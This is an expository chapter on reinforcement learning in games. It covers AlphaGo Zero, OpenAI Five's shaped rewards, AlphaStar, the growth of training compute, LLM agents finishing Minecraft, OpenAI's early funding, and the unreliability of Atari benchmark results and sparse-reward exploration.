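Training also applies a small penalty to large weights. The improved network guides the next search better, and that search produces better targets. After three days and 4.9 million games, AlphaGo Zero won 100 games to none against the version that had defeated Lee. A larger network trained for 40 days on 29 million games. The published results are against earlier programs, not people, but some of those programs had beaten top human players, which leaves little doubt that AlphaGo Zero was far stronger than any human.

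DeepMind then used almost the same method in AlphaZero, a program that learned chess and the Japanese game shogi. AlphaZero used 5,000 of Google's tensor processing units (TPUs), chips designed for neural networks, just to play the training games. After a few hours of training in chess, it could outplay Stockfish, a leading conventional program.

### OpenAI Five

AlphaGo's search requires a perfect copy of the game that the program can run forward, and both players can see the whole Go board. Neither is true of *Dota 2*, in which two teams of five players each control a hero and try to destroy the other team's base. Players can't see the enemy most of the time. In *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Berner, Brockman and colleagues (2019) report that a game involves about 20,000 choices for each hero, compared with about 150 moves in Go, and that between 8,000 and 80,000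 actions are available at an average step. Their agent, OpenAI Five, chose actions without search, using a policy with 159 million weights and a recurrent layer, which carries a memory from one step to the next.

Four groups of machines did the training:

- Between 80,000 and 172,800 processor cores ran the games. They ran them at half the normal speed, since this allowed slightly more than twice as many games at once.
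- Between 500 and 1,440 GPUs ran the network forward to choose actions for about 60 situations at a time.
- Between 480 and 1,536 more GPUs calculated gradients, averaged them and changed the weights.
- A central store held the latest weights for the other machines to collect.

The agent played against its newest version in 80% of the games and against older versions in the rest. It learned with Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), which is related to A3C's learning rule. PPO divides the new probability of each action by its probability when the agent played it, and removes the incentive to move this ratio more than 20% from 1 in the direction the advantage favours. This keeps one batch of games from changing the policy too much.

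At first the machines sent data only after a game had ended, when some of it could be hours old. Berner and colleagues found that the resulting gradients were often useless or harmful. In the final system, the machines sent 34 seconds of play at a time. Small experiments showed that learning slowed considerably even when the data came from a version of the network only about eight versions old. Using each step two or three times could halve the speed of learning, and using it eight times could prevent the agent from learning to play competently. DQN, by contrast, could use each stored step about eight times because Q-learning is off-policy.

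Training was spread over ten months and ran for 180 days of that time. OpenAI announced a total of about 45,000 years of play. The published details support a total of roughly that size. Around 7 million weight updates, each on 2 million steps of 0.133 seconds, come to 59,000 years if the agent used every step once. The updates took 770±50 petaflop/s-days of computing.

In April 2019 OpenAI Five beat OG, the reigning world champions, 2–0. It had lost to two professional teams the previous August. OpenAI then let the public play against it for four days, and it won 99.4% of 7,257 games, losing to 29 teams. Opponents abandoned the game in nearly half of its wins, but its win rate is still 99.0% when those games are excluded.

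The match with OG used only 17 of the game's 117 heroes, and OpenAI removed items that let a player control several units. Hand-written rules, not the network, bought items, chose which abilities to improve and directed the courier that delivers purchases. The agent received about 16,000 numbers describing everything visible to its team, whereas a person has to click around the screen to find the same information. Its average reaction time was 217 milliseconds, slightly shorter than a typical human's 250. The victory is therefore evidence that the agent was good at strategy and teamwork in a reduced version of *Dota 2* that didn't require it to read the screen.

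### A reward written by hand

With one reward at the end of a 45-minute game, it is hard to tell which of thousands of choices helped. OpenAI's team therefore rewarded events that players generally consider good or bad. These are some of the values:

| Event | Reward | Who receives it |
|---|---|---|
| Winning the game | 5 | Whole team |
| Destroying an enemy barracks | 6 | Whole team |
| Destroying a tower | 2.25 to 4.5 | Whole team |
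| Gaining gold | 0.006 per unit | One hero |
| Gaining experience points | 0.002 per point | One hero |
| Dying | −1 | One hero |
| Killing an enemy hero | −0.6 | One hero |
| Standing in the wrong part of the map | −0.15 per second | One hero |

The reward for a kill was negative because a kill also brought gold and experience, and the deduction kept the total from becoming too large. The program also subtracted the enemy team's average reward, so that no event could benefit both sides. Because heroes become stronger and collect rewards faster late in a game, it multiplied everything except the reward for winning by 0.6 for every ten minutes played. After half an hour, a barracks was worth about 1.3, while a win was still worth 5.

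The remaining adjustment divided rewards within a team:

hero's reward = (1 − τ) · own reward + τ · team average

The weight τ (tau), which OpenAI called team spirit, began at 0.3 and rose to 1. Early in training, heroes learned mainly from their own rewards, which made it clearer which actions had led to reward. By the end of training, the heroes shared all their rewards.

The agent also had to take distant rewards into account. It counts rewards over a period roughly equal to the length of a step divided by 1 − γ, where γ is the discount factor. This period was about 7 seconds for DQN, and it rose from one minute to 14 minutes for OpenAI Five.

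A small experiment tested an agent rewarded only for winning or losing. It learned more slowly than agents trained with the shaped reward, but reached a skill rating of 155, well above the roughly 105 of a hand-written program that could defeat beginners. The version that beat OG had a rating of 254, and a difference of 8.3 means winning about 80% of games. Competent play did not require the detailed reward, but nobody tested whether an agent could reach the champions' level without it. The mathematical conditions under which added rewards leave the best policy unchanged did not hold here either, so the agent's style may partly reflect its designers' view of good *Dota*.

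### AlphaStar

DeepMind's *StarCraft II* agent, AlphaStar, relied more openly on human play. In *Grandmaster Level in StarCraft II Using Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues (2019) first trained it to imitate 971,000 recorded games. They then used reinforcement learning to reward it for winning, with extra rewards for following openings sampled from human games. Without these extra rewards, the agent would hardly ever have discovered some strategies, because they require a long series of steps that help only in combination.

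Ordinary self-play can also cycle between strategies when one beats a second, the second beats a third, and the third beats the first. DeepMind therefore trained a league of 12 agents. Three main agents, one for each of the game's races, were trained to beat all the others, and the other nine were trained to find weaknesses. Saved copies stayed in the league as opponents so that a main agent could not forget how to counter an old strategy. According to Berner and colleagues, the part of the network that estimated values during training also received information hidden from the player, which helped it learn.

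An early version of AlphaStar, DeepMind's StarCraft II system, beat the professionals Dario Wünsch and Grzegorz Komincz 5–0 each in December 2018. Each of its agents had trained for the equivalent of up to 200 years of play. It played one race on one map and could see everything visible to its units at once. Komincz won a later game against a version that had to move a camera around the map, as people do.

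For the final version of AlphaStar, DeepMind kept the camera view, limited the rate of actions and anonymously entered agents for all three races on the public European server. AlphaStar ranked above 99.8% of active players. This is a weaker result than beating a world champion, but the conditions were much closer to those people play under.

Each of the 12 agents trained on 32 TPUs for 44 days. If each TPU was an eight-core board running at a third of its rated speed, training all 12 agents took about 2,400 petaflop/s-days. That estimate could be much too high, since assuming a third of rated speed overstated DQN's computation thirtyfold.

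### The growth in computation

OpenAI's chart of the largest training runs shows a 300,000-fold growth in computing power, which implies about 1,700 petaflop/s-days for AlphaGo Zero. If computing power had kept doubling every two years, as it had before, it would have grown only sevenfold over the same period.

The computation figures for AlphaGo Zero and OpenAI Five, 1,700 and 770 petaflop/s-days, count different things. OpenAI Five's figure covers only the weight updates, which made up about 30% of the cost. In AlphaGo Zero's 40-day run, the weight updates covered 3.1 million batches of 2,048 positions, at about 17 billion multiply-adds per position. Counting these operations directly gives less than 10 petaflop/s-days. Nearly all of the 1,700 must therefore have gone into self-play, which used 1,600 simulations per move to produce good training data.

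Ryan Carey's 2018 paper for the research group AI Impacts, *Interpreting AI Compute Trends*, argued that this growth would soon become unaffordable. The price of computation was falling far more slowly than the largest runs were growing, so the cost of those runs was rising tenfold every 1.1 to 1.4 years. At that pace, if the largest run cost $10 million in 2018, one would cost $100 billion between 2022 and 2024. Carey concluded that the trend could last at most another 3.5 to 10 years, depending on how much companies or governments were willing to spend.

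The original pace ended even sooner. OpenAI reported 3,640 petaflop/s-days for its language model GPT-3 in 2020, only about twice the figure for AlphaGo Zero, whereas the trend implied a more than 500-fold increase. The research group Epoch AI estimates that training GPT-4, released in 2023, took about 2 × 10²⁵ operations, or some 240,000 petaflop/s-days, and that the computing power used in the largest training runs grew four- to fivefold a year. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said that GPT-4 had cost more than $100 million. Carey was right that the rate could not last, but companies were willing to pay for slower growth, mainly in language models.

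### One agent, one game

None of this computation produced an agent that could play a game it had not been trained on. AlphaZero used one method for chess, shogi and Go but trained a separate network for each. AlphaStar used a different main agent for each StarCraft II race. Even Agent57, which in 2020 passed the human benchmark on all 57 Atari games, was trained separately on each game.

Espeholt and colleagues trained one IMPALA network on all 57 Atari games at once, for 11.4 billion frames, and it reached a median human-normalised score of 59.7%. Its mean score was 177%, compared with 958% for IMPALA agents trained on one game each. But in DeepMind Lab, a single agent trained on 30 tasks did better than 30 agents trained on one task each. Those tasks share the same graphics and controls, so something learned in one can help in another, whereas Atari games have little in common.

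When the publisher of *Dota 2* added items to the game or the team gave OpenAI Five more information, OpenAI altered the trained network by a procedure it called surgery. New inputs, for example, started with weights of zero, so they had no effect until training changed those weights. The team performed surgery more than 20 times. To check the result, it trained a second agent from scratch on the final version of the game. This took two months and 150 petaflop/s-days, about a fifth of the 770 used for the original agent, and the new agent won over 98% of its games against the old one. Much of the original computation had gone into development, and the repeatedly altered network had stopped improving at a lower level than a network trained from scratch could reach.

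### General models that play games

By 2026, general-purpose models that had not been built to play games were finishing some of them. In *A team of Gemini 4 Argon agents beats Minecraft*, Faldor, Singh and Raileanu (2026) put four agents based on Google's model into a randomly generated *Minecraft* world and told them to defeat the Ender Dragon, the game's final boss. The agents wrote 2,783 short programs to control their players, shared notes, and divided the work among themselves. They won after 27 hours and 14 minutes, having died 605 times.

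The agents improved during the run by writing down what had gone wrong, rather than by first playing thousands of games of *Minecraft* to learn from a reward. According to Tom's Hardware's *Google DeepMind says four AI agents beat Minecraft in 27 hours*, they spent about half the run on the dragon fight before one agent found that the team could build pillars of dirt to reach the crystals that heal the dragon. Tom's Hardware estimates that the four players cost about $520 at half-price introductory rates.

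This achievement is narrower than a person finishing *Minecraft*. The difficulty was set to Easy, and the agents received text instead of images, including data that human players cannot see. A ready-made software library found paths for them. Exame's *IA do Google morre 605 vezes antes de zerar Minecraft* (2026) also points out that the model's training data included information about the game, and that a single run cannot show how often the agents would succeed.

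Dreamer, a DeepMind agent published in *Nature* in 2025, learned by reinforcement learning to collect a diamond in *Minecraft*, a much earlier goal than the dragon. It trained inside the game for nine days without any human example or description of how to play, although Shibu (2025), in *Google’s AI Is Getting Really Good at Minecraft*, describes it as learning without training on the game. By the end of training, it could find a diamond in under 30 minutes, about as fast as a skilled player.

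Shunyu Yao, then a researcher at OpenAI, offered an explanation for the difference in his 2025 essay *The Second Half*. He argued that researchers had concentrated on algorithms and later on environments, but that the most important missing part was prior knowledge, which language models acquire from text rather than from reinforcement learning. On this view, OpenAI's earlier agents struggled with web pages and unfamiliar games because they started without any knowledge of what a button or a door was for.

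The *Minecraft* run fits Yao's claim, since the agents knew from the start that they needed iron, diamonds and a portal. But it does not separate the effect of that knowledge from that of the tools. Tom's Hardware mentions another run, on the harder Normal setting, in which a single Claude Opus 5 agent defeated the dragon in under four hours with one death. That agent had 37 ready-made tools for high-level actions, while the Gemini team had to write its own programs. Both models had read about *Minecraft*, so the large difference in time and deaths must have other causes, and the tools are an obvious one.

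ARC-AGI-3, a set of new games whose rules the player has to discover, is a better test because there is no guide to remember. According to the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs it, people can solve all of the games, but the best general model scored about 0.5% when the test came out in March 2026. That model had plenty of general knowledge, which was evidently not enough. In September, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% under the foundation's standard conditions and 99.9% with OpenAI's own system for managing the model's context. The gains since March depended on improved models and, as the two September scores show, on how they kept track of what they had already tried.

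Yao's claim also fits some of the older agents better than others, because prior knowledge helps most where practice is limited. AlphaStar needed human games to find strategies that random play would almost never reach. AlphaGo Zero trained without human games and became stronger than AlphaGo, but it had exact rules, a clear winner and a simulator that could play millions of games.

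## How the research field grew, and how reliable its results were

DeepMind and OpenAI, both founded after the decade began, built most of the famous game-playing agents of the 2010s. Much of what they started from came from universities, including the Arcade Learning Environment (ALE) and some of its developers. As the agents grew, experiments became so expensive that researchers often ran each one only a few times. Later studies found that many published comparisons were less certain than they looked.

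### From Alberta to DeepMind

Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman founded DeepMind in London in November 2010. Hassabis and Legg had met at a neuroscience unit of University College London. The founders wanted to build AI that could learn almost any task, and they began with Atari games. Their early investors included the venture capital firms Founders Fund and Horizons Ventures, as well as Elon Musk, who later co-founded OpenAI.

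The University of Alberta in Edmonton was already a centre of reinforcement learning research. Yavar Naddaf started the work on Atari games there with a thesis in 2010, and he developed it into the Arcade Learning Environment (ALE) with Marc Bellemare, Joel Veness and Michael Bowling. Bellemare and Veness then joined DeepMind and co-wrote the 2015 paper on the deep Q-network (DQN). David Silver, who also co-wrote that paper, had taken his doctorate at Alberta. DeepMind opened an office in Edmonton in 2017. The 2017 paper by Machado and colleagues lists Bowling at both the university and DeepMind.

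These moves brought designers of the test and builders of the best-known agent into the same company. Bellemare, Veness and Bowling still co-wrote that 2017 paper, which criticizes how researchers were using the ALE, including DeepMind's methods.

Google bought DeepMind in January 2014, after Facebook had also shown interest. The press reported prices from $400 million to $650 million. The Atari results reportedly attracted Google, but the first paper on them had appeared only about five weeks earlier, so Google had presumably seen them before publication. DeepMind needed a rich owner to pay for salaries and computing. By 2020 it had published more than a thousand papers, 13 of them in *Nature* and *Science*.

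Yann LeCun, Yoshua Bengio and others founded the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR) in 2013 for work on deep learning. Within a few years it ranked with the two leading machine learning conferences, NeurIPS (called NIPS until 2018) and ICML, both dating from the 1980s. Deep RL had no meeting of its own when DeepMind presented its first Atari agent at a NIPS workshop on deep learning in December 2013. In 2015 the AAAI conference held a workshop on general competence in video games, which Machado and colleagues call the first on the subject. NIPS held a Deep Reinforcement Learning Workshop that December.

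Bao, Lu and Li (2026), in *Persistence Paradox in Dynamic Science*, followed the careers of more than 5,000 scientists who had published at leading machine learning conferences in the decade before deep learning took over. Those who had been successful, or who belonged to established teams, adapted more slowly to deep learning. Scientists who stayed close to their earlier subjects published more papers, but after 2012 their papers had less impact. The study covers machine learning as a whole and finds associations, so it cannot show how much any RL researcher lost by keeping to linear methods.

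### OpenAI and the cost of Dota 2

OpenAI began partly as a response to Google's lead. In May 2015 Sam Altman wrote to Elon Musk that AI was probably unstoppable and that it would be good for someone other than Google to build it first, according to *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*. They announced OpenAI that December as a non-profit. Altman and Greg Brockman had planned to raise $100 million, but Musk wanted to announce a $1 billion commitment so that the project would not look hopeless. OpenAI says the non-profit eventually raised less than $45 million from Musk and more than $90 million from other donors.

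A discount from Microsoft let OpenAI buy more computing with that money. PC Gamer's *Microsoft might be all-in on OpenAI now* describes emails in which Microsoft executives discuss the 2016 deal. OpenAI paid $10 million for computing with a list price of $60 million, and its hourly price for a GPU was $0.24 instead of the usual $1.15. It used up the three-year allowance in half that time.

In August 2017 OpenAI's program beat a leading professional at *Dota 2* in a live show match. This was a one-against-one version of the game, much simpler than the five-a-side matches that OpenAI Five played later. Participants have since described the win as the moment when OpenAI decided to look for far more money. The emails that OpenAI (2024) published during its legal dispute with Musk suggest that the decision was already under way:

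- On 12 June, two months before the match, Ilya Sutskever told Musk that every *Dota* experiment used more than 1,000 processor cores and that OpenAI needed ten times as many GPUs within one or two months. Musk replied the next day that they should find the cheapest way to stop computing from being a constraint.
- On 12 July, Sutskever asked to expand from 600 GPUs to 5,000, at a cost of up to $12 million for equipment and $5–6 million for a year's running costs. He also expected hardware spending to grow exponentially every year.
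- On 13 July, Brockman reported that Musk thought a non-profit had been right at the start but might not be right any longer. Eight days later Brockman proposed a for-profit company from 2018.
- On 11 August, the night of the win, Musk wrote: "Time to make the next step for OpenAI. This is the triggering event."

Even before the *Dota* agent won in public, then, training it had persuaded the founders that they needed more computing power. The win gave them a reason to act at once and something to show funders. OpenAI chose which emails to publish while defending itself in court, and it had an interest in showing that Musk had favoured a for-profit company. But the dates of the messages are more reliable than people's memories. At a trial in 2026, according to AM 870 The Answer, Sutskever testified that discussion of a for-profit company had begun with the *Dota* victory, but that discussion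 already appears in the July emails. The jury found that Musk had sued too late, so the case ended without a verdict on its merits, according to WTOP News' *Could anything but profit steer AI?* (2026).

Microsoft's emails show that, a few weeks after the match, Altman asked the company's chief executive, Satya Nadella, for help with the five-a-side game, which Altman thought would need about $300 million of computing at list prices. Microsoft's staff calculated that the deal would lose the company about $150 million and turned it down. Some also doubted the project's purpose. Harry Shum, a Microsoft executive, thought Altman was "all about gaming and beating human champions", perhaps because of DeepMind.

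The founders could not agree on who would control a for-profit company, and Musk left the board in February 2018. That December he told the others that OpenAI needed billions of dollars a year. OpenAI created a capped-profit company in March 2019, and Microsoft invested $1 billion the same year. By then OpenAI's interest in games was fading. Altman had written to Musk in December 2018 that OpenAI would consider model-free RL (RL without a learned or given model of the environment) complete after a final *Dota* tournament. He also reported fast progress on language.

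### The gap between companies and universities

Sutskever also explained in his emails why universities fell behind. For years, he wrote, a company with a large cluster could run more experiments than a university but could not finish any single one much faster. The advantage was small enough that a good academic group could compete with Google. Then several groups worked out how to use hundreds of GPUs and CPUs on one experiment. He estimated that a laboratory now needed a cluster 10 to 100 times larger to compete.

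In July 2017 he estimated that Google Brain, another of Google's AI laboratories, had around 100,000 GPUs and that Facebook's laboratory had 15,000 to 20,000. He thought that DeepMind allowed each researcher 50 and had rented 5,000 more for AlphaGo. These are a competitor's guesses, in an email that asked for money to buy GPUs. But published systems clearly did use more computing power over time. A single GPU could train the 2015 DQN on one game in a week or two, while OpenAI Five used up to 1,536 GPUs just to calculate its weight updates.

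Even ordinary Atari research was expensive to do carefully. Five runs on each of 60 games, at a week per run on one GPU, take 50,400 GPU-hours. At the prices in Microsoft's emails, that would have cost a customer paying list price about $58,000 and OpenAI about $12,000. Testing a rival algorithm the same way would have doubled the cost.

Researchers with less computing power looked for smaller experiments. The widely used Atari 100k test limits an agent to 100,000 choices, or just under two hours of play, whereas the usual 200 million frames amount to about 38 days. MinAtar replaces the console's games with simplified versions that take much less computing to train on. Other researchers chose five or ten Atari games whose results predict those on the full set. Castro (2025), who has worked on small experiments at Google, argues in *The Formalism-Implementation Gap in Reinforcement Learning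 Research* that carefully designed experiments on small problems can produce findings that hold on the full set of Atari games. Small experiments let universities study how algorithms learn, but they cannot show how an agent behaves after a thousand times more training.

### Counting the papers

The number of RL papers at the leading conferences rose every year from 2017 to 2025. Khanbayov and Kurban (2026), in *Topical Phase Transitions in Artificial Intelligence Research*, collected 80,814 papers from ICLR, ICML, NeurIPS and the main conferences on language processing and computer vision. They found about 138 RL papers in 2017 and 1,202 in 2025.

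Most of that increase came from the growth of the conferences themselves. The five published 2,445 papers in 2017 and 19,800 in 2025, while RL's share rose only from 5.6% to 6.1%. In 2025, the share was higher at the conferences most concerned with algorithms, at 9.6% for NeurIPS and 8.8% for ICLR. Large language models overtook RL as the most common topic during 2024.

The totals depend on what counts as an RL paper. Khanbayov and Kurban used software to extract key phrases from titles and, where available, the researchers' own keywords. Their count of 1,202 papers for 2025 includes related labels such as "offline reinforcement learning" and "multi-agent reinforcement learning", and the label "reinforcement learning" alone gives about 595. Both counts could omit papers that used RL as one tool among several and didn't name it in the title or keywords. The sample also excludes robotics conferences,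 which published a great deal of RL research.

Their series begins in 2017, two years after DQN appeared in *Nature*, so it misses the first part of the boom. *Deep Reinforcement Learning That Matters* (Henderson, Islam and colleagues, 2018) plots the yearly number of RL publications found through Google Scholar searches for an earlier period, which also rose steeply. But Google Scholar also returns theses, preprints and papers that merely mention RL, so these counts show how interest in RL spread across a much wider literature and cannot be joined with the later series into one curve.

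Growth in the number of conference papers on RL sped up in 2024 and 2025, when companies were using RL to train language models. Khanbayov and Kurban suggest that this use produced a second wave of RL research. The rise from 138 papers to 1,202 is therefore a poor measure of how much game-playing agents alone increased interest in the subject.

### Memorised games and sticky actions

The evidence did not always improve as the number of papers grew. The first serious problem was that the ALE was perfectly repeatable, so an agent could score well by memorising a sequence of moves.

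Members of the Alberta group built a program called the Brute to find out how far this could go. It works as follows:

1. The Brute plays a game and records every action, together with what followed. It treats each history of play as a separate state.
2. It stores these histories as a tree, in which each branch is a different next action.
3. It works backwards from the ends of the branches to find the sequence with the highest total score. Since nothing in the game is random, one try of each branch is enough.
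4. It plays the best sequence found so far, with an occasional random action that may lead to a better one.

The Brute learns nothing it could use if the game changed slightly. Yet its inventors reported in 2015 that it beat the best learning method of the time in 45 of 55 games.

Researchers had already tried to make memorisation harder. DeepMind had DQN do nothing for up to 30 frames at the start of each test, and Nair's group started its tests from positions taken from a person's games. Both methods vary the start, but the game stays predictable after that, so the Brute still does well. The initial delay has no effect in *Freeway*. OpenAI Gym instead held each action for a random number of frames, so agents couldn't react to anything that happened during those frames.

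Machado and colleagues proposed a simpler remedy called sticky actions. On every frame, the emulator ignores the agent's new action with probability 0.25 and repeats the previous one:

action carried out = the agent's new action, with probability 0.75; the previous action, with probability 0.25

A change of action takes effect on time about three times in four, one frame late about one time in five, and later still in the remaining cases. The average delay is a third of a frame. An agent that watches the screen can correct for these delays, unlike one that replays a memorised sequence. If a sequence needs 20 exactly timed changes of action, the chance that all 20 happen on time is 0.75²⁰, or about 0.3%.

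The table gives average scores late in training, after 50 million frames, with and without sticky actions. The linear learner is Blob-PROST.

| Game | Brute | Brute, sticky | Linear | Linear, sticky | DQN | DQN, sticky |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Asterix* | 6,909 | 308 | 4,173 | 3,411 | 3,501 | 3,123 |
| *Beam Rider* | 1,132 | 428 | 2,098 | 1,851 | 4,687 | 4,552 |
| *Freeway* | 1.1 | 0.0 | 32.1 | 31.8 | 32.2 | 31.6 |
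| *Seaquest* | 621 | 81 | 1,340 | 1,204 | 1,397 | 1,431 |
| *Space Invaders* | 1,432 | 148 | 723 | 583 | 673 | 687 |

The Brute had the highest score in *Asterix* and *Space Invaders* without sticky actions, but lost more than 60% of its score in every game when they were added. DQN's score fell by 11% in *Asterix* and changed very little in the other games, so its success in these five games did not depend on memorised sequences. The linear learner lost almost a fifth of its score in two games, which suggests that it may have relied slightly on their exact timing.

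### Random seeds and implementation details

Chance affects an RL experiment even when the game has no randomness. The random seed, the number that starts a program's random number generator, determines the network's initial weights and the agent's exploratory actions. Supervised learning runs with different seeds still train on the same photographs, but in RL a small early difference leads the agent to different situations. It then trains on different data and may never discover what the agent in another run found in the first hour.

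Henderson and colleagues measured how much the random seed affects results in MuJoCo tasks. In one experiment they trained a policy-gradient algorithm ten times to make a simulated two-legged animal run, changing only the seed. They divided the runs into two groups of five and averaged each group. The two learning curves were so far apart that a reader would have taken them for different algorithms, and a standard statistical test found a significant difference. At the time, many papers reported five runs or fewer.

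Details that papers often described briefly or not at all could change which algorithm performed better. These included the size of the network, the function applied to each unit's output and the scaling of the reward. Several research groups had also published code for the same algorithm, and these versions learned at noticeably different rates. A difference between two algorithms' results could therefore come from how they were programmed rather than from the algorithms themselves.

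Castro collects later examples from Atari games. The developers of a method called SimPLe reported that it beat Rainbow on the two-hour Atari test. Another group then made Rainbow much stronger by adjusting its settings for this short training period. DQN also improved significantly when researchers changed only the formula for adjusting its weights, replacing the one DeepMind had used in 2015 with a newer one called Adam. When a new method is better tuned than the old one, its advantage may come from the tuning.

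### Conclusions from a handful of runs

Comparing algorithms on only a few runs can easily mislead. Suppose two algorithms are equally good. Both score 100 on average, with a standard deviation of 20 between runs, so about two-thirds of runs score between 80 and 120. A researcher runs both and compares their average scores. The table gives the chance that one of them will appear at least 15 points better.

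| Runs of each algorithm | Chance of a false gap of 15 points or more |
|---|---|
| 3 | 36% |
| 5 | 24% |
| 20 | 2% |

Choosing the best result makes the problem worse. If a researcher tries five useless changes to the algorithm, runs each three times and keeps the best, that one will score about 113 on average. A reader who sees only that version would conclude that the change improved the algorithm by 13%.

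In *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (2021), Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues ran several recent algorithms 100 times on each of the 26 games in the two-hour Atari test, then examined how much the results would have varied with only a few runs. The median scores from a few runs were so uncertain that some published rankings of these algorithms were unreliable. They also traced part of the apparent progress to differences in how researchers had tested their agents.

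They recommend reporting a range of plausible scores instead of a single figure. Researchers can calculate this range by repeatedly drawing random samples from the runs they already have, without needing hundreds of runs. They also prefer the interquartile mean, which discards the lowest and highest quarters of the results and averages the rest. The ordinary mean can depend on two or three games with enormous scores, and the median would stay the same even if an agent's score fell to zero in the worst 28 of 57 games.

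These findings matter more for some results of the boom than for others. When DeepMind added experience replay, the score in *Breakout* rose from 3 to 241, which is far too much for lucky random seeds to explain. But prioritised replay raised the duelling network's score in *Enduro* by only about 2%, from 2,258 to 2,306, which could easily be chance. The large systems have a different weakness, which is that outsiders could not check them independently. OpenAI trained two agents for *Dota 2* at full scale, and the second confirmed that the method could work again. But outsiders could not afford to repeat the experiment, so they had to rely on OpenAI's account of which parts of the system were necessary.

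### What benchmarks did for the field

A benchmark is a shared test that lets researchers compare methods by their scores. Using the ALE's games, researchers could see that Double DQN, prioritised replay and duelling networks each improved scores, and then combine them in Rainbow. A university group could also use the published DQN scores to show that a linear method scored nearly as well, without retraining DQN.

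Scores from different papers were less comparable than they appeared in the tables. Machado and colleagues found that some papers ended a training episode when the agent lost a life, while others continued to the end of the game. Some measured training in games and others in frames. An agent that plays well survives longer, so a fixed number of games gives it more practice than a poor agent. Skipped frames also made scores harder to compare. Researchers still often copied old scores into their tables because rerunning every earlier method took too much computation.

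Many researchers followed DeepMind in reporting the score of the best version of an agent from its whole training run, which also made unstable methods look better. In *Centipede*, the linear learner reached a high score early in training and then lost most of it, but a table of best scores would show only the peak. Machado and colleagues recommended reporting the average score over the previous 100 training games at four points, up to 200 million frames, so that groups with less computing power could compare results at the earlier points.

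Tuning also weakened the claim that the methods were general. The ALE separated games for tuning from games for testing, but later researchers did not always keep them separate. Some chose settings using the whole collection, and some chose them separately for each game. A high score then showed that a method could do well on games it had been tuned on, but not that it would work on a new one.

Castro believes that researchers have spent too much effort on showing that an agent outscores its rivals and too little on finding out why, which makes the methods hard to use elsewhere. He notes that most practical applications of RL have needed a team of specialists.

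Castro also points to a gap between the mathematics of RL and the programs that implement it. RL algorithms are usually defined for a Markov decision process, a model in which the current state and action contain everything needed to predict what comes next. A single Atari frame does not meet that condition, so agents receive several stacked frames. He found that changing the number of stacked or skipped frames can greatly alter DQN's score. These choices are part of the problem the agent has to solve, but papers often treat them as minor coding details.

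Software libraries make some of these choices without the user noticing. By default, the popular libraries Dopamine and Gymnasium continue an episode after the agent loses a life, while CleanRL and Stable-Baselines3 end it. In Castro's tests, this setting alone could have a large effect on DQN's results. Two researchers who report scores for the same algorithm on the same game may therefore have trained it on different tasks.

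Castro compared DQN and Rainbow on several selections of Atari games, with five runs per game, and found that their ranking depended heavily on the selection. The comparison doesn't show how often published rankings would change if different games were used. Rainbow has a large advantage over DQN across all 57 games. Rankings are more likely to be misleading in the many papers that compare similar algorithms on a small selection to save computing power, since each paper may use different games.

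Castro wants researchers to keep using the ALE. Many now think it has little room left for improvement because agents already score so highly, but he argues that this matters only if the purpose is to play Atari well. The games are still useful for testing algorithms because reviewers know them, they vary in difficulty, and their designers had no RL algorithm in mind. He recommends returning to the Alberta group's practice of tuning on some games and testing on others, and then examining each game separately to see where a method helps.

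## Games in which points are rare

The 2015 deep Q-network (DQN) excelled at *Breakout* but scored nothing in *Montezuma's Revenge*. An agent that presses buttons at random in *Breakout* soon hits a brick and scores points it can learn from. In *Montezuma's Revenge*, rewards are sparse, meaning so rare that an agent acting at random almost never earns one.

An agent that never receives a reward has nothing to learn from. If the rewards are always zero, Q-learning pulls all its estimates towards zero, so the agent has no basis for choosing one action over another. Policy-gradient methods have the same problem, because no action ever turns out better than the critic predicted.

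### The first key

In 2012 Bellemare and colleagues singled out *Montezuma's Revenge* as a game that seemed to need planning far beyond their methods. The player guides an explorer through a labyrinth with 24 rooms per level, and the first points come from a key in the first room. *Playing Atari Games with Deep Reinforcement Learning and Human Checkpoint Replay* (Hosu and Rebedea, 2016) describes the route. The explorer has to go down two ladders, cross the screen and a suspended platform, jump over a monster and climb another ladder, then return almost to the start to open a door.

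Suppose an agent had to make ten particular choices in a row to score its first point, each from the joystick's 18 actions. Playing at random, it would get all ten right about once in 18¹⁰, or 3.6 × 10¹², tries. At 15 choices a second, that many tries would take about 75,000 years.

The key is easier to reach in the real game than this calculation suggests, because many different sequences lead to it and several of the 18 actions often have the same effect. In *Exploration by Random Network Distillation*, Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018) report that a random agent picks up the key once every few hundred thousand steps and leaves the first room once every few million. DQN should therefore have received the reward occasionally, but too rarely to learn much from it. If three of the million steps in its replay memory carry a reward, and each update samples 32 steps, about one update in 10,000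 includes a rewarded step.

Poor exploration only partly explains DQN's score of zero on Montezuma's Revenge. Later agents with far more experience and no special exploration method reliably reached about 2,500 points, roughly half the human average of 4,753. Part of the remaining difficulty is the discount. Rewards in this game can be hundreds of steps apart, and with a discount of 0.99, a reward 300 steps away counts for only 5% of its value. With a discount of 0.999 it counts for 74%, and Burda and colleagues found that this change greatly improved their agent's scores.

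*Pitfall!* is even harder. It has only 32 treasures in 255 rooms, and many actions lose a few points. Ordinary agents learn to avoid losing points by standing still or pacing back and forth near the start.

### Starting in the middle of a person's game

The emulator can save and restore a game, so training games do not have to start at the beginning. Hosu and Rebedea saved 100 positions from a person's play and started each of DQN's training games from one of them, chosen at random. Some of these positions were close enough to a reward for random exploration to find it. Hosu and Rebedea also ended every training game after 30 seconds, so that the replay memory would not fill up with scenes of the explorer standing still.

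After 50 million frames of training, the agent averaged 379 points in *Montezuma's Revenge* when started from a separate set of 100 saved positions, compared with 177 for random play from saved positions. These scores are not comparable with results from the start of the game, because a saved position may put the explorer right next to a reward. The agent learned to collect nearby items but still ran into monsters, since losing a life does not reduce the score.

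Hosu and Rebedea also tried storing 5.5 hours of human play in a second replay memory and drawing half of each training batch from it. This agent scored only 218, perhaps because the recording contained few rewarded steps, though it also trained for less than a third as long. Both methods need someone who can already play the game.

### Bonuses for rarely seen states

A more general approach is to pay the agent for reaching states it has rarely visited. The program adds a bonus to the game's own reward:

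bonus = β / √N(s)

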